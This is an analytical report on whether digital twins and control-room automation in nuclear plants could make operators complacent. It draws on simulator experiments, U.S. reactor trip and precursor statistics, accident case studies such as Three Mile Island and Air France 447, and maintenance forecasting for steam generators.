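| Experiment | Participants | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues (2009) | 6 | Slower with more automation when it was unreliable | 0.16 |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | 3 at each level | Worse performance with high automation | 0.07 |
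| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | 20 air traffic controllers | Better by hand than with an unreliable aid | 0.14 |

None of these results is significant alone, but all three are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. Fisher's method, which combines p-values from independent experiments, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the three together. I wouldn't rely much on that number, because the experiments measured different things and it is easy to pick results that point in the same direction. Still, the three results are poor evidence that the effect is absent.

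This reflects a disagreement about whether the lumberjack effect is a universal prediction or only a tendency. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as universal, so a realistic experiment in which it doesn't appear is a serious problem for it. If it is only a tendency, which training, good displays or spare time can offset, one null result is unsurprising. The second reading is easier to defend but less useful to a designer, who needs to know whether the tendency will show up in a particular control room. The original study's more careful statement, that realistic experiments have so far shown "no reliable pattern", seems about right. Eight crews are too few to support its stronger claim that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

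### Ordinary performance and a French experiment

The Halden experiment did not measure how well the crews performed when everything worked, so it could test only the lumberjack effect's prediction about performance when automation fails.

An experiment at the French utility EDF, also in 2002, did measure this. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, participants worked through routine procedures more efficiently when the procedures were automated (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014). The degree of automation had no significant effect on their performance after a failure, their awareness or their workload.

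Most of the participants were engineers, although a summary table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators. They worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the procedure system. The statistical test's degrees of freedom are consistent with a sample of only six people. A sample that small can show a strong benefit, but a moderate loss would probably go undetected. The researchers concluded that they needed more sensitive measures.

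### Looking for operators who were out of the loop

In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power and carried out basic monitoring along the way. The operators stepped in when something failed. They had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. The experiment seemed a good test of whether high automation leaves people out of the loop.

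The researchers searched for out-of-the-loop episodes in stages, looking for drops in awareness and performance, checking video and simulator logs, and interviewing the operators afterwards. A process expert also watched each crew and pressed a button when the crew appeared to lose track of the plant. Of 144 cases, 127 were judged to be in the loop and 17 (12%) were judged to be probably out of it. After experts examined those 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

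This result is hard to interpret. The researchers varied the staffing, the displays, the difficulty of the scenarios and how transparent the automation was, but the degree of automation stayed high. There was no group with less automation for comparison, so even a confirmed rate of 12% could have been better or worse than normal. An outside observer may also fail to notice when an operator calmly believes something false.

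Jamieson and Skraaning's reanalysis of a 1998 Halden experiment raised a more basic problem. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting by measuring how many automatic devices, such as controllers and protections, were at work in each scenario, how long they ran and how often people took over from them manually. Almost any sorting was possible, depending on how they combined these measures.

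A digital twin's degree of automation will also be hard to classify, and it could change minute by minute. During one leak, a twin might estimate the water level, recommend a procedure and leave the valves to the crew, while an ordinary controller holds the pressure. Rules that depend on a twin's degree of automation will need to specify the task.

Some of what a twin does may not replace human work. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, quotes a standard definition of automation as a machine carrying out a function that a person used to carry out. Control room operators never calculated the distribution of neutrons in the core every second, so a twin that displays it can't erode a skill they had, although they may still trust the display too much.

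### What counts as a failure of the aid

The objection most relevant to digital twins is that the procedure system itself never failed. A valve stuck in the plant, and the system stopped because it could not continue. Wickens and colleagues would have wanted a test in which the system disappeared without warning, suggested a wrong step or left out something critical. They point out that a fault-management aid could quite plausibly help more the more it does, as long as the aid itself keeps working.

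Skraaning and Jamieson took this up in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. They draw on three aviation events in which there was more to the failure than an isolated fault in the automation. Their proposed categories are easier to see in the leaking vessel:

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example in the leaking vessel |
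|---|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation breaks, loses power or has a programming error | The twin's screen goes blank |
| Systemic | The automation works as designed, but with bad data or outside the conditions it was built for | The gauge sticks at 5.0 m, and the twin keeps showing 5.0 m while the vessel drains |
| Interaction breakdown | The design hides or misrepresents what the automation is doing | The twin loses its data and continues on the model alone, but the screen looks the same |

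They place mistakes by people and organisations, such as poor training or switching the automation off by accident, in a separate group.

This correction is useful because an engineer could examine the twin in the second row and find nothing wrong with its arithmetic or software, even though it shows the crew a false water level. Counting only broken automation as failure would leave out the slow sensor drift described earlier, which may be the most dangerous error a twin can make.

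Even under the wider definition, the Halden experiment doesn't test over-reliance. The crews had a procedure that would not move on and a valve that was visibly in the wrong position, which gave them reasons to start looking for trouble. A twin that shows a steady 5.0 m gives a crew a reason to stop looking. None of the operator experiments described here tested a digital twin, let alone one that gave wrong advice, and the simpler procedure system at Halden gave no wrong advice either.

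The gap extends beyond nuclear power. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that used systemic failures. Most of the failures they classified involved the automation entering an unexpected or hidden mode. Their review was one of 15 commentaries on the 2024 article. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, none of the 15 defended the usual choice of failures as representative of real work. Xing and Hughes Green, writing about nuclear regulation, shared Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about simple laboratory tasks.

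Cooke takes a still broader view in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, placing failures within a system of several people and machines. For a digital twin, that system would include the technician who calibrated the gauge and the engineer who decided which sensors to use. This view is more complete but much harder to reproduce in a simulator, and Skraaning and Jamieson worry that a definition covering everything would be impossible to test.

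Their own categories are also limited, because they describe what happened to the machine, and nobody has yet shown that crews respond differently to each kind.

### Showing operators what the automation is doing

One common proposal is to make automation more transparent. Chen and colleagues (2014) distinguish three levels of transparency: the automation's goal, the reasons for its course of action, and its predictions, including their uncertainty. For the leaking vessel, a transparent twin might show its goal of holding the level at 5.0 m, the weight of only 0.2 it gives the gauge, and its prediction that the level will stay constant.

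An operator who sees that the model is weighted most heavily and does not include a leak has a reason to ask whether the gauge is right, which could save the crew. But if the gauge has stuck at 5.0 m, the model agrees with it, and showing this information makes the wrong answer more convincing.

Reviews by Bhaskara and colleagues (2020) and van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) indicate that transparency can improve awareness and the way people use automation, including how they recover when it is wrong. In many of the experiments, people supervised uncrewed vehicles, and the automation erred because it lacked information, such as a road block or a change in the commander's plans. Participants could check its reasoning against what they already knew. A nuclear crew could do the same if it knew that a maintenance team had just closed a valve but nobody had updated the twin. The crew would be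 much less able to spot an error if it and the twin depended on the same bad sensor.

Skraaning and Jamieson, who have studied transparency in full-scope simulators, advise using it with restraint. More explanation also gives a crew more to read, and they have little time to read during a disturbance.

### Testing novices first and operators afterwards

To get around the shortage of operators, researchers at the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility first ran three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks. They then ran a fourth with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale, full-scope simulator. The NRC says this experiment further validated the earlier findings.

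Researchers could test digital twins at a reasonable cost by comparing a dozen display designs with students, discarding most of them, and saving licensed operators for the two or three that look promising. This approach is probably most reliable for simple tasks, such as reading a gauge or following a step, and less reliable for deciding that a trusted estimate must be wrong.

Newer work is also moving closer to safety-critical situations. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) studied automation in a simulated emergency procedure, which each participant performed at two levels of automation. They focused on workload but also name lost awareness and misplaced trust as risks. Researchers at Halden have begun simulator experiments on systemic failures in nuclear process control. They will first test whether such failures cause crews real trouble, and will look at remedies only if the failures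 do.

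## Plant records and accident reports

Simulator experiments can cover only a few dozen upsets, but American power reactors have had thousands since 1988. Their records show how much rarer upsets have become and give some idea of whether those that still occur are harder to handle. They reveal far less about severe accidents, because there have been so few.

### Unplanned shutdowns since 1988

In *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Johnson and Ma (2023) used the event reports that utilities file with the NRC to count unplanned reactor trips from 1988 to 2022. They give rates per critical year, meaning a year's worth of hours with the chain reaction running.

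Most trips are "general transients", which don't directly impair the systems that remove decay heat. The turbine may trip, for example, or a sensor may send a false signal. Other events take away something the plant normally uses for cooling, such as the condenser, which removes heat from the turbine's steam, or off-site power from the grid. The rates below are based on Johnson and Ma's yearly counts, summed over the first five years and the last five.

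| Event | 1988–1992 | 2018–2022 | Fall in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General transient | 974 (2.43 per critical year) | 194 (0.44) | 82% |
| Loss of the condenser | 95 (0.24) | 12 (0.027) | 89% |
| Loss of off-site power | 23 (0.058) | 3 (0.007) | 88% |

Routine events have become much rarer, but digital twins can't be the main reason. By 1997 the rate of general transients had already dropped from 3.1 to 0.9 per critical year, about four-fifths of the total fall to 2022. Johnson and Ma measure the trend without explaining it. Better maintenance and training probably helped, and closing trip-prone plants would lower the average even if no other plant improved.

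Outside scrutiny could also reduce reactor trips. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), through which plant operators review each other, visits units every four years. According to NucNet, it now also collects quarterly data from more than 400 reactors, using about 60 indicators. A utility that installs a digital twin this year will probably be under this scrutiny too, so the twin would not be the only possible explanation for a later fall in trips.

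The table also bears on the selection effect, in which automation removes the easy upsets and leaves the hard ones. If that had happened across the fleet, the more serious events should make up a growing share, but they fell slightly faster than the others. For every 100 general transients, there were about 12 losses of the condenser or off-site power in the early period and 8 in the later one. The later figure rests on only 15 events, so the safest reading is that the mix shows no sign of getting harder. The table covers only what went wrong at the plants, so it doesn't show whether crews handled the same faults better or worse than their predecessors did.

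NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, gives an average of 41 rapid shutdowns a year over the last five full years, down from a peak of 69 in 2013.

### Failures of digital equipment

In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) found 43 failures of digital instruments and controls among 1,580 utility event reports from 2016 to 2023. The share of reports involving these failures rose from 1.37% in 2016 to 5.56% in 2023.

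Plants have been installing more digital equipment, which may explain why the share of reports involving digital failures doubled. The share would also double if digital failures held steady while the total number of reports halved. Digital faults caused 19 unexpected trips, or about 5.6% of all unexpected trips in the period. That count leaves out the trips that digital controllers prevented, since a prevented trip doesn't produce a report.

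Liu and colleagues also searched the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations database, which includes less serious events. They found 636 potential digital failures from 1997 to 2023. Plant process computers, core monitoring systems, safety displays and operator aid computers accounted for 235, or 37%. These systems are the closest thing to a monitoring twin in most control rooms, because they collect readings and calculate what the operators see.

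Some failures would have been obvious, such as a computer that stopped working. Others included lockups and incorrect output, and a locked-up display may keep showing an old value. Liu and colleagues don't report how long operators took to notice, and they caution that frequent failures aren't necessarily dangerous. The database gives no cause for 433 of the 489 failures involving hardware or for 109 of the 178 involving software, so it can't show how often over-reliance made things worse.

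A fair comparison of plants before and after they went digital would require knowing how many devices were in service and how long each had run. Neither database records this consistently, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the data can't yet support routine estimates of failure rates. Oak Ridge expects its BWRX-300 twin to reduce unplanned shutdowns, but this is still a forecast, which doesn't require such data.

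### Severity by calculation

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks events by conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event would have gone on to damage the reactor core, given what had failed. For broken equipment that didn't cause a trip, analysts calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it was out of order. An event is generally a precursor if the result is at least one in a million (the threshold is higher for some trips), and an important precursor if it is at least one in 10,000.

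This is close to conditional severity, but the crew's contribution comes from a risk model. If a twin made operators slower to notice a leak, the calculated probability would likely stay the same until someone changed the model's figure for human error.

The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Yet the total calculated risk from precursors showed no trend (p = 0.7). Two important precursors, both losses of off-site power, made up about 65% of that risk.

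The hypothesis about automation would predict few events and no fall in total risk, but chance could easily produce the same pattern when two events in ten years account for most of that risk. Even the trend in the number of precursors depends on the years chosen. The NRC found a significant fall for 2014–2023 (p = 0.01), but Hunter found none after moving the period forward by one year (p = 0.6).

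Six of the ten precursors in 2024 involved emergency diesel generators or their ventilation. At Catawba in South Carolina, analysts counted 274 days of exposure to a failed ventilation control for one diesel generator's room. A monitoring twin might find such faults earlier, although a generator that is idle most of the year provides little live data. An inattentive control-room crew isn't the obvious explanation for these cases, so they provide little evidence for or against complacency.

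### What a decade without core damage can rule out

No American power reactor has suffered core damage in the past ten years. Suppose such accidents happen at random at a constant rate r. The chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is then:

P(none) = e^(−rT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives r = ln 20 / T, or about 3/T. In Johnson and Ma's tables, the fleet had no losses of off-site power in 2022, when it ran for 86.02 critical years, so their upper bound is 3/86.02, or about 0.035 a year.

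According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 95 reactors were under NRC oversight in 2025, including one in Michigan that had yet to restart. The other 94 would accumulate 940 reactor-years in a decade. If none had a severe accident, the upper bound on the accident rate would be 3/940, or about 0.003 per reactor-year. A common benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, so a decade without a severe accident would still be consistent with a rate about 30 times as high. The fleet would need 30,000 reactor-years without a severe accident, or about 320 years of operation, to bring the upper bound down to the benchmark.

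A real increase in the rate of core damage would be hard to detect even across the whole fleet. At the benchmark rate, the fleet would have a 91% chance of going a decade without core damage. If every plant adopted a digital twin and the rate tripled, the chance would still be 75%.

Looking at each transient separately doesn't help much. Johnson and Ma counted 437 general transients from 2013 to 2022, and none damaged a core. The upper bound on the chance of core damage per transient is therefore 3/437, or about 0.7%. A plant with one transient every two years would need that chance to be below 0.02% to meet the benchmark, even if nothing else could damage its core.

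Accident investigations show, in more detail than any table of trips, how people lose track of a system when they rely on a machine for information about it, but they can't supply the missing rate.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor. The turbine tripped, pressure in the reactor coolant rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The reactor then shut down automatically. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping.

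When a lamp on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. But the lamp showed only that the signal holding the valve open had ended, and nothing on the panel directly measured the valve's position.

Emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. The crew then cut their flow because a gauge showed a high level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates coolant pressure, and the operators had learned never to let it fill completely. But steam was forming elsewhere in the system while the level in the tank stayed high. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the block valve and stopped the leak, and about half the core melted.

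The lamp resembles a twin that has lost its data and is running on its model alone, because both display what should have happened. A twin that compared pressure, temperature and water flow might have revealed the leak, provided that its model allowed for steam in places that normally hold only water.

But the operators overrode emergency pumps that were working correctly, so this was not a case of trusting automation too much. The presidential commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been a relatively minor incident if they had left the pumps running. The closest the crew came to complacency was in how they read an ordinary thermometer. The pipe behind the relief valve was hot, which should have suggested that the valve was open, but it had been leaking for months and the crew was used to high readings.

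Much of what went wrong at Three Mile Island had nothing to do with over-reliance. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and closed valves blocked the backup supply of water to the steam generators for about eight minutes. The type of relief valve that stuck open there had also stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

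### The blackout of August 2003

The closest match to a digital twin in these accidents is the electricity grid's state estimator. It combines measurements from power lines and substations with a model of the network to calculate how much power each line is carrying. Another program then uses the result to test whether the grid could survive the loss of one more line.

On 14 August 2003, the estimator at the Midwest's grid coordinator stopped giving usable results shortly after noon because it had the wrong status for a line in Indiana. An analyst switched off its automatic runs to fix the problem and forgot to switch them back on. Colleagues noticed about two hours later, but by then a second line was out of service and the model didn't include that change either. The estimator was fully working again at 4:04 p.m., about two minutes before the cascade began.

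The alarm system at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, failed at 2:14 p.m. without any warning to its operators. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, but no alarms sounded. Other utilities called to report signs of trouble, but the operators' screens seemed normal, and for a long time they didn't accept that the grid was in danger. At about 4:06, another major line disconnected under the extra load. Within minutes, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

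The failure at FirstEnergy was an error of omission on a large scale. The operators had come to treat silence as evidence that all was well, and they discounted independent reports of problems. A crew whose twin had stopped updating could easily do the same. The coordinator's failure was different, because the analyst knew the estimator had a problem but made a mistake in restoring it.

The comparison has limits. A reactor's protection system can shut down one plant, whereas each grid line that disconnected to prevent damage pushed more power onto neighbouring lines. The American and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout also blamed inadequate tree trimming and FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system's weaknesses. Working alarms would have helped a great deal, but they would not have corrected the inadequate tree trimming.

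Johnson and Ma count 12 losses of off-site power at American reactors in 2003, the most in any year since 1988. Many of them occurred at plants caught in the blackout.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. When the computers detected that the measured speeds no longer agreed, the autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

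The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the crew never carried out the recovery, which begins with lowering the nose. When the measured speed became very low, the system rejected the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. The warning sometimes returned when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to trigger it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

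This is a severe form of the out-of-the-loop problem. The crew had to take over a difficult aircraft with almost no notice, and the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. But the automation did signal its failure, roughly as Bainbridge recommended, by disconnecting with an audible warning when it detected bad data. A twin that warns operators that its estimate may be unreliable is better than one that shows a false 4.9 m, but the warning won't help much if the crew can't work out what to do next.

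A reactor crew is usually in a better position than those pilots were, because automatic shutdown puts a reactor in a much safer condition and an aircraft in cruise has no equivalent. French accident investigators also found causes that would have endangered even an alert crew, including probes prone to icing and the confusing stall warning.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control of the aircraft, and the stuck-valve incident at Davis-Besse also ended harmlessly. Investigators write their longest reports about disasters. To estimate how often a handover from automation has severe consequences, researchers would also need records of the harmless handovers, few of which get a detailed public account.

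### A handover at Waterford

Hunter's report contains one of these harmless cases. On 21 March 2024, a main transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor tripped automatically. The feedwater control system then detected a deviation in the steam generators' water level and switched all its regulating valves to manual. In manual, the valves don't respond to a reactor trip, so operators had to cut the flow themselves.

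Before they did, the excess water cooled the reactor so much that coolant pressure dropped below 1,684 pounds per square inch and triggered the signal for emergency injection. The pressure recovered before any water went in. Hunter puts the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, below the plant's threshold for a precursor.

As on the Air France flight, people had to take over an automated task just when they were busiest. At Waterford, the reactor had already shut down and other safety systems were working, so a short delay had small consequences. Hunter doesn't report how quickly the operators noticed the change to manual control, or whether they had expected the valves to move on their own. We would need those details to tell complacency from an ordinary delay.

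### Missed warnings in the Idaho analysis

In *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Joe, Hettinger and colleagues (2023) want to use AI to search plant records for early signs of trouble. At Idaho National Laboratory, they began by examining the unintended start of an emergency diesel generator at a utility's plant. Their method traces who was supposed to control each part of the work, what information each person received and where that control broke down.

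They found that perceived schedule pressure was an important underlying cause. The pressure exposed weak coordination within and between departments and strained the plant's normal procedures, and someone eventually made the mistake that started the diesel. People missed signs of trouble even though they had no digital twin to rely on. An automated system might have detected the conflict between departments if the relevant information was in its data, but it could also have made a hurried planner less likely to call a colleague.

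Joe and colleagues give the flooding of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011 as a much graver example. In December 1999 a storm surge had flooded the Blayais plant in France above the level its designers had allowed for, and cut off power. They argue that the Japanese utility could have prevented the disaster if it had recognised the similarity. That may be too confident, since the utility might have recognised the danger and still not paid to remove it. But the example shows a weakness of digital twins, because the warning came from a plant in another country. A twin fed only by live data from Fukushima would have shown a healthy reactor until the earthquake and tsunami.

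Joe and colleagues start from the assumption that most significant events could have been prevented or mitigated if someone had picked up weak signals in time. Neither this assumption nor their statement that the programme will reduce significant events is a measured result. After an accident it is easy to find the condition report that mattered, but the plant will also have filed thousands of reports that led to nothing. To test the idea, researchers would have to give the software only the records available before each event, and count its false alarms as well as its successes.

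They also assume that minor events and near misses have the same underlying causes as significant ones, and differ because some barrier held. If so, a utility could learn about severe accidents from its many minor events. The assumption is plausible for problems such as poor procedures, but less convincing for a plant's overall risk, because two of Hunter's 74 precursors accounted for most of the total.

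### When automation or monitoring prevents harm

In the same Waterford event, automation worked as intended. The fire damaged the transformer that should have taken over the supply to one set of safety equipment. A diesel generator powered that equipment instead, and emergency feedwater received its automatic signal to start. If the diesel had failed too, the event would have been considerably more serious.

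The Cooper plant in Nebraska provides a good example of monitoring. In August 2022, workers put a pump into service that they had installed a month earlier. About six hours later, a control room alarm showed that one of its bearings was too hot. The utility investigated, found oil leaking from two bearings, and declared the pump inoperable. Someone had overtightened a nut during installation. The plant repaired the pump and returned it to service within a week. Without the alarm, the pump could have kept running until it failed.

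A twin might have done better than this simple temperature alarm by detecting that the bearing was warming faster than the load could explain. Or it might instead have learned from the pump's first hours to treat a hot bearing as normal.

The Cooper case is in Hunter's report because the utility had to tell the NRC about an inoperable pump that breached its operating rules. If the alarm had come during a test before the pump was needed, there might have been no public report. Liu and colleagues found about 5 digital failures a year in the reports to the NRC and about 24 a year in the industry's database, which gives a rough idea of how many stay below the reporting threshold, although they screened the two sources differently.

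Even the industry's database mostly collects things that went wrong. If a twin advises a crew to reduce power and no trip follows, nobody can be sure that a trip would have happened otherwise. The vendor has a reason to count this as a success, and the plant may have no reason to record it. Public records therefore probably understate what monitoring prevents, while sales material may overstate it. A utility could get a fairer count by logging each of the twin's warnings before anyone knows the outcome, then recording what engineers find when they open the equipment.

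## Safety decisions made outside the control room

The surest way to check a warning about a component is to open the component up, but a plant usually has to wait for an outage (a planned shutdown) to do that. Engineers therefore have to decide how long they can leave the component alone. Digital twins will probably affect these slower decisions first.

### Clogged steam generators

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes inside each steam generator and boils a separate supply of water around them. Metal plates hold the tubes steady. The boiling water rises through holes in the plates, and over the years iron oxide builds up and clogs them. This disturbs the flow and can make the tubes vibrate and, in extreme cases, break. A broken tube lets radioactive water leak into the steam side.

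*Digital twin-based hybrid framework for steam generator clogging prognostics* (Jaber, Remy and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin that would help EDF decide when to clean steam generators. Cleaning means stopping the reactor and adding solvents, so EDF doesn't want to do it too early. The team, most of whom work for EDF, write that clogging poses no major safety threat, although they list tube rupture among its possible effects.

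The twin starts from a physical simulation of how water and steam flow through the generator, how much iron oxide the water can dissolve, and how fast the oxide settles in the holes. The simulation leaves out one known electrical effect on the deposits. Simulating 60 years takes five or six hours, so the team also trained faster surrogate models.

Seven of the simulation's inputs are uncertain. In a companion paper on the method, *Fusion of heterogeneous data for robust degradation prognostics*, Jaber, Remy and colleagues (2025) ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for these inputs. The resulting curves varied so widely that on their own they were almost useless for predicting when a generator would need cleaning, so the team added two kinds of data.

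| Source | What it provides | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical simulation | Curves of clogging over decades | Any time | Uncertain inputs and no controlled laboratory experiments to check it against |
| Camera inspection | A direct view of the holes, usually only in the top plate | During outages | Rare and noisy |
| Regression tool (ESTICOL) | An indirect estimate from routine plant tests | Much more often | Depends on the camera results and can do poorly on other types of generator |

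To combine them, the twin gives more weight to simulated curves that pass close to the measurements. In simplified form, a curve's weight is proportional to:

exp( −(measured − simulated)² / 2σ² )

Here σ is the typical error of the measurement. If a camera inspection shows 45% clogging and σ is 5 points, a curve that gives 50% gets 55 times the weight of one that gives 60%. If σ is 10 points, it gets less than three times the weight. In the 2026 paper, Jaber and colleagues assume as a working hypothesis that engineers know σ for each kind of measurement. If engineers set σ too low, the forecast will look more certain than it should.

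The companion paper fitted the model separately to three periods separated by chemical cleanings. The input that most affects how fast deposits grow was lower after each cleaning. A value learned before a cleaning may therefore be wrong afterwards, and engineers will need new measurements before they can rely on the forecast again.

Adding the data narrowed the forecast of remaining life, the time until clogging reaches a chosen threshold. Jaber and colleagues show this in graphs but give no dates or probabilities in the text. They report no actual cleaning decision, and making the method available to EDF's maintenance engineers is still a next step.

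### Choosing when to clean

An invented example shows how such a forecast could change a decision. A plant has outages planned in 18, 36 and 54 months. The twin's best estimate is that clogging will reach the threshold in 40 months, and the engineers accept at most a 5% chance that it will do so before they clean. The table assumes normally distributed forecast errors.

| Clean at | Chance of reaching the threshold first, if the forecast's standard deviation is 8 months | The same chance, if it is 2 months |
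|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.3% | Almost 0% |
| 36 months | 31% | 2.3% |
| 54 months | 96% | Almost 100% |

The engineers have to clean at the first outage if they use the wide forecast, but can wait until the second, 18 months later, if they use the narrow one. The expected date is the same in both, so the cleaning is delayed because the narrow forecast looks more certain.

If that certainty came from setting σ too low, and the real standard deviation is still 8 months, the plant is taking a 31% risk that its engineers put at 2.3%. They read the forecast correctly and applied a sensible rule, so rereading the forecast would not reveal the problem, and they would have to look inside the generator to find it.

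### When forecasts replace inspections

Jaber and colleagues' method needs camera inspections, and they don't propose dropping them. But the usual business case for condition-based maintenance, which means servicing equipment when its condition calls for it instead of at fixed intervals, is that the plant does less of this work. If a plant skips an inspection because of a forecast, it loses a chance to find out that the forecast is wrong.

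Suppose a generator is 30% clogged and the twin predicts that clogging will grow by 10 percentage points a year, reaching a threshold of 60% in three years. Clogging actually grows by 15 points a year. An inspection after 18 months would find 52.5% instead of the expected 45%, and the engineers could correct the forecast. If they skip that inspection because the forecast shows plenty of time, the generator crosses the threshold after two years and is 75% clogged when they inspect it after three.

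The regression tool might use routine tests to catch the error, but engineers fitted it to camera results, so fewer inspections would probably weaken it too. Both of the twin's apparent sources of data therefore depend on camera inspections.

Inspecting only the equipment that a twin flags creates another blind spot. If 10 of 100 similar valves are worn, and the twin flags 8 of them along with 12 sound ones, engineers who open those 20 learn that the twin raises false alarms but nothing about the two worn valves it missed. Opening 20 of the other 80 at random would give them a 44% chance of finding at least one. That is a lot of extra work for less than an even chance, although repeating it at later outages would improve the odds.

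Inspections also carry risks, so a utility shouldn't keep every old one as a precaution. Opening equipment costs money, can expose workers to radiation, and can lead to reassembly errors, such as the overtightened nut at Cooper. The best candidates for removal are probably inspections that overlap with another independent measurement, while an inspection that provides the only direct look at a component is a much poorer candidate.

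### A utility's monitoring centre

*Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Al Rashdan, Tylecote and colleagues, 2024), describes condition monitoring at a large, unnamed North American utility. Sensors track vibration and electric current on several hundred machines. Wireless readers photograph or otherwise digitise several hundred ordinary gauges every 15 minutes. More than a thousand models compare the data with each machine's normal behaviour, and engineers at a central monitoring centre look into the differences.

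The utility also has software that it calls a digital twin. It calculates how much electricity a plant should be producing and traces any missing megawatts to causes such as a leaking valve. Al Rashdan and colleagues say that the software doesn't meet their definition of a digital twin, and its main purpose is efficiency.

The utility says its monitoring has caught deteriorating equipment early and prevented failures. But Al Rashdan and colleagues also report that false positives and false negatives can account for up to 80% of detected anomalies. The figure is hard to interpret because false negatives are faults the software didn't detect. Staff blame unreliable sensors but don't know exactly why the sensors are unreliable.

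These conditions are unlikely to produce complacency. If four alerts in five are false, a planner who ignores every alert will be right 80% of the time. The more immediate danger at this utility is that someone dismisses a real warning. Better sensors would reduce that danger, but they would also give staff a reason to start treating the absence of an alert as proof that a machine is healthy.

For now, maintenance planners read the centre's recommendations and work them into the schedule by hand. Al Rashdan and colleagues treat this mainly as an inefficiency, since it is slow and may not put the most urgent jobs first. This is also when a person who knows the machine can disagree with the model. A utility that automates the scheduling would need to add another step where that person can object.

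### Whether a degraded pump can stay in service

The safety function assessed in an operability determination may be very different from the equipment's routine work. A standby pump might run for an hour in each routine test but need to pump much hotter water for days in an accident. Even a twin that predicts the next test perfectly could be poor at predicting how the pump would perform in an accident.

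The utility's software has a related weakness. It relies mainly on data from steady operation and is poor at identifying transients, which are periods when conditions change quickly. An engineer could reasonably use it to show that a pump's vibration has stopped rising. To conclude that the pump would survive an accident, the engineer would also need a physical argument or a test under harsher conditions.

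Before anyone makes this determination, someone has to notice the problem. Plant staff write condition reports on problems ranging from minor leaks to serious faults, and experienced colleagues spend hours each week sorting them. Idaho National Laboratory's MIRACLE program processes the reports in milliseconds and predicts what a human reviewer would decide. It could affect which equipment gets attention, although it isn't a digital twin because it has no live model of the plant.

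A program trained on past decisions, such as MIRACLE, doesn't vary from day to day as a human reviewer might, but it can learn the mistakes its reviewers had in common and repeat them every time. Al Rashdan and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit of MIRACLE's consistency when they write that it removes subjective bias.

### What a regulator could ask for

If a utility submits a twin's forecast as evidence for inspecting its steam generators less often, the most useful thing the regulator could request is a list of the twin's old forecasts alongside what later inspections found. If the twin gave 20 forecasts with 90% ranges, about 18 of the measurements should fall inside them. If only 14 did, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because correctly sized ranges would contain 14 or fewer of the measurements only about 1% of the time.

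A single generator has too few inspections for this test, so a utility would have to pool results from several, and collect them before it cuts back on inspections. If it stops inspecting before then, it can show the regulator only that its forecasts agree with one another.

### Stein's case against easy reliance

Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute in Washington, writes about reviewers who themselves use AI to summarise submissions, check them against requirements or flag anomalies, but he never mentions digital twins. He wants regulators to ask whether anyone will catch the AI's errors, since it will certainly make some.

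A reviewer who has read fifty good AI summaries of long submissions may start to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong (habituation). If the summary of a submission on steam generators discusses only clogging, she may not think to ask about cracks (what Stein calls hypothesis narrowing). After several years, few people in her office may still be able to check submissions without the tool. Each of her colleagues may also assume that someone else has read the original.

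Stein thinks a fairly good tool is more dangerous than a bad one, because an agency would soon abandon a bad one. This fits the utility's experience with false alarms. It also means a successful trial, like a short laboratory experiment, can't show how carefully staff will check the tool after ten years.

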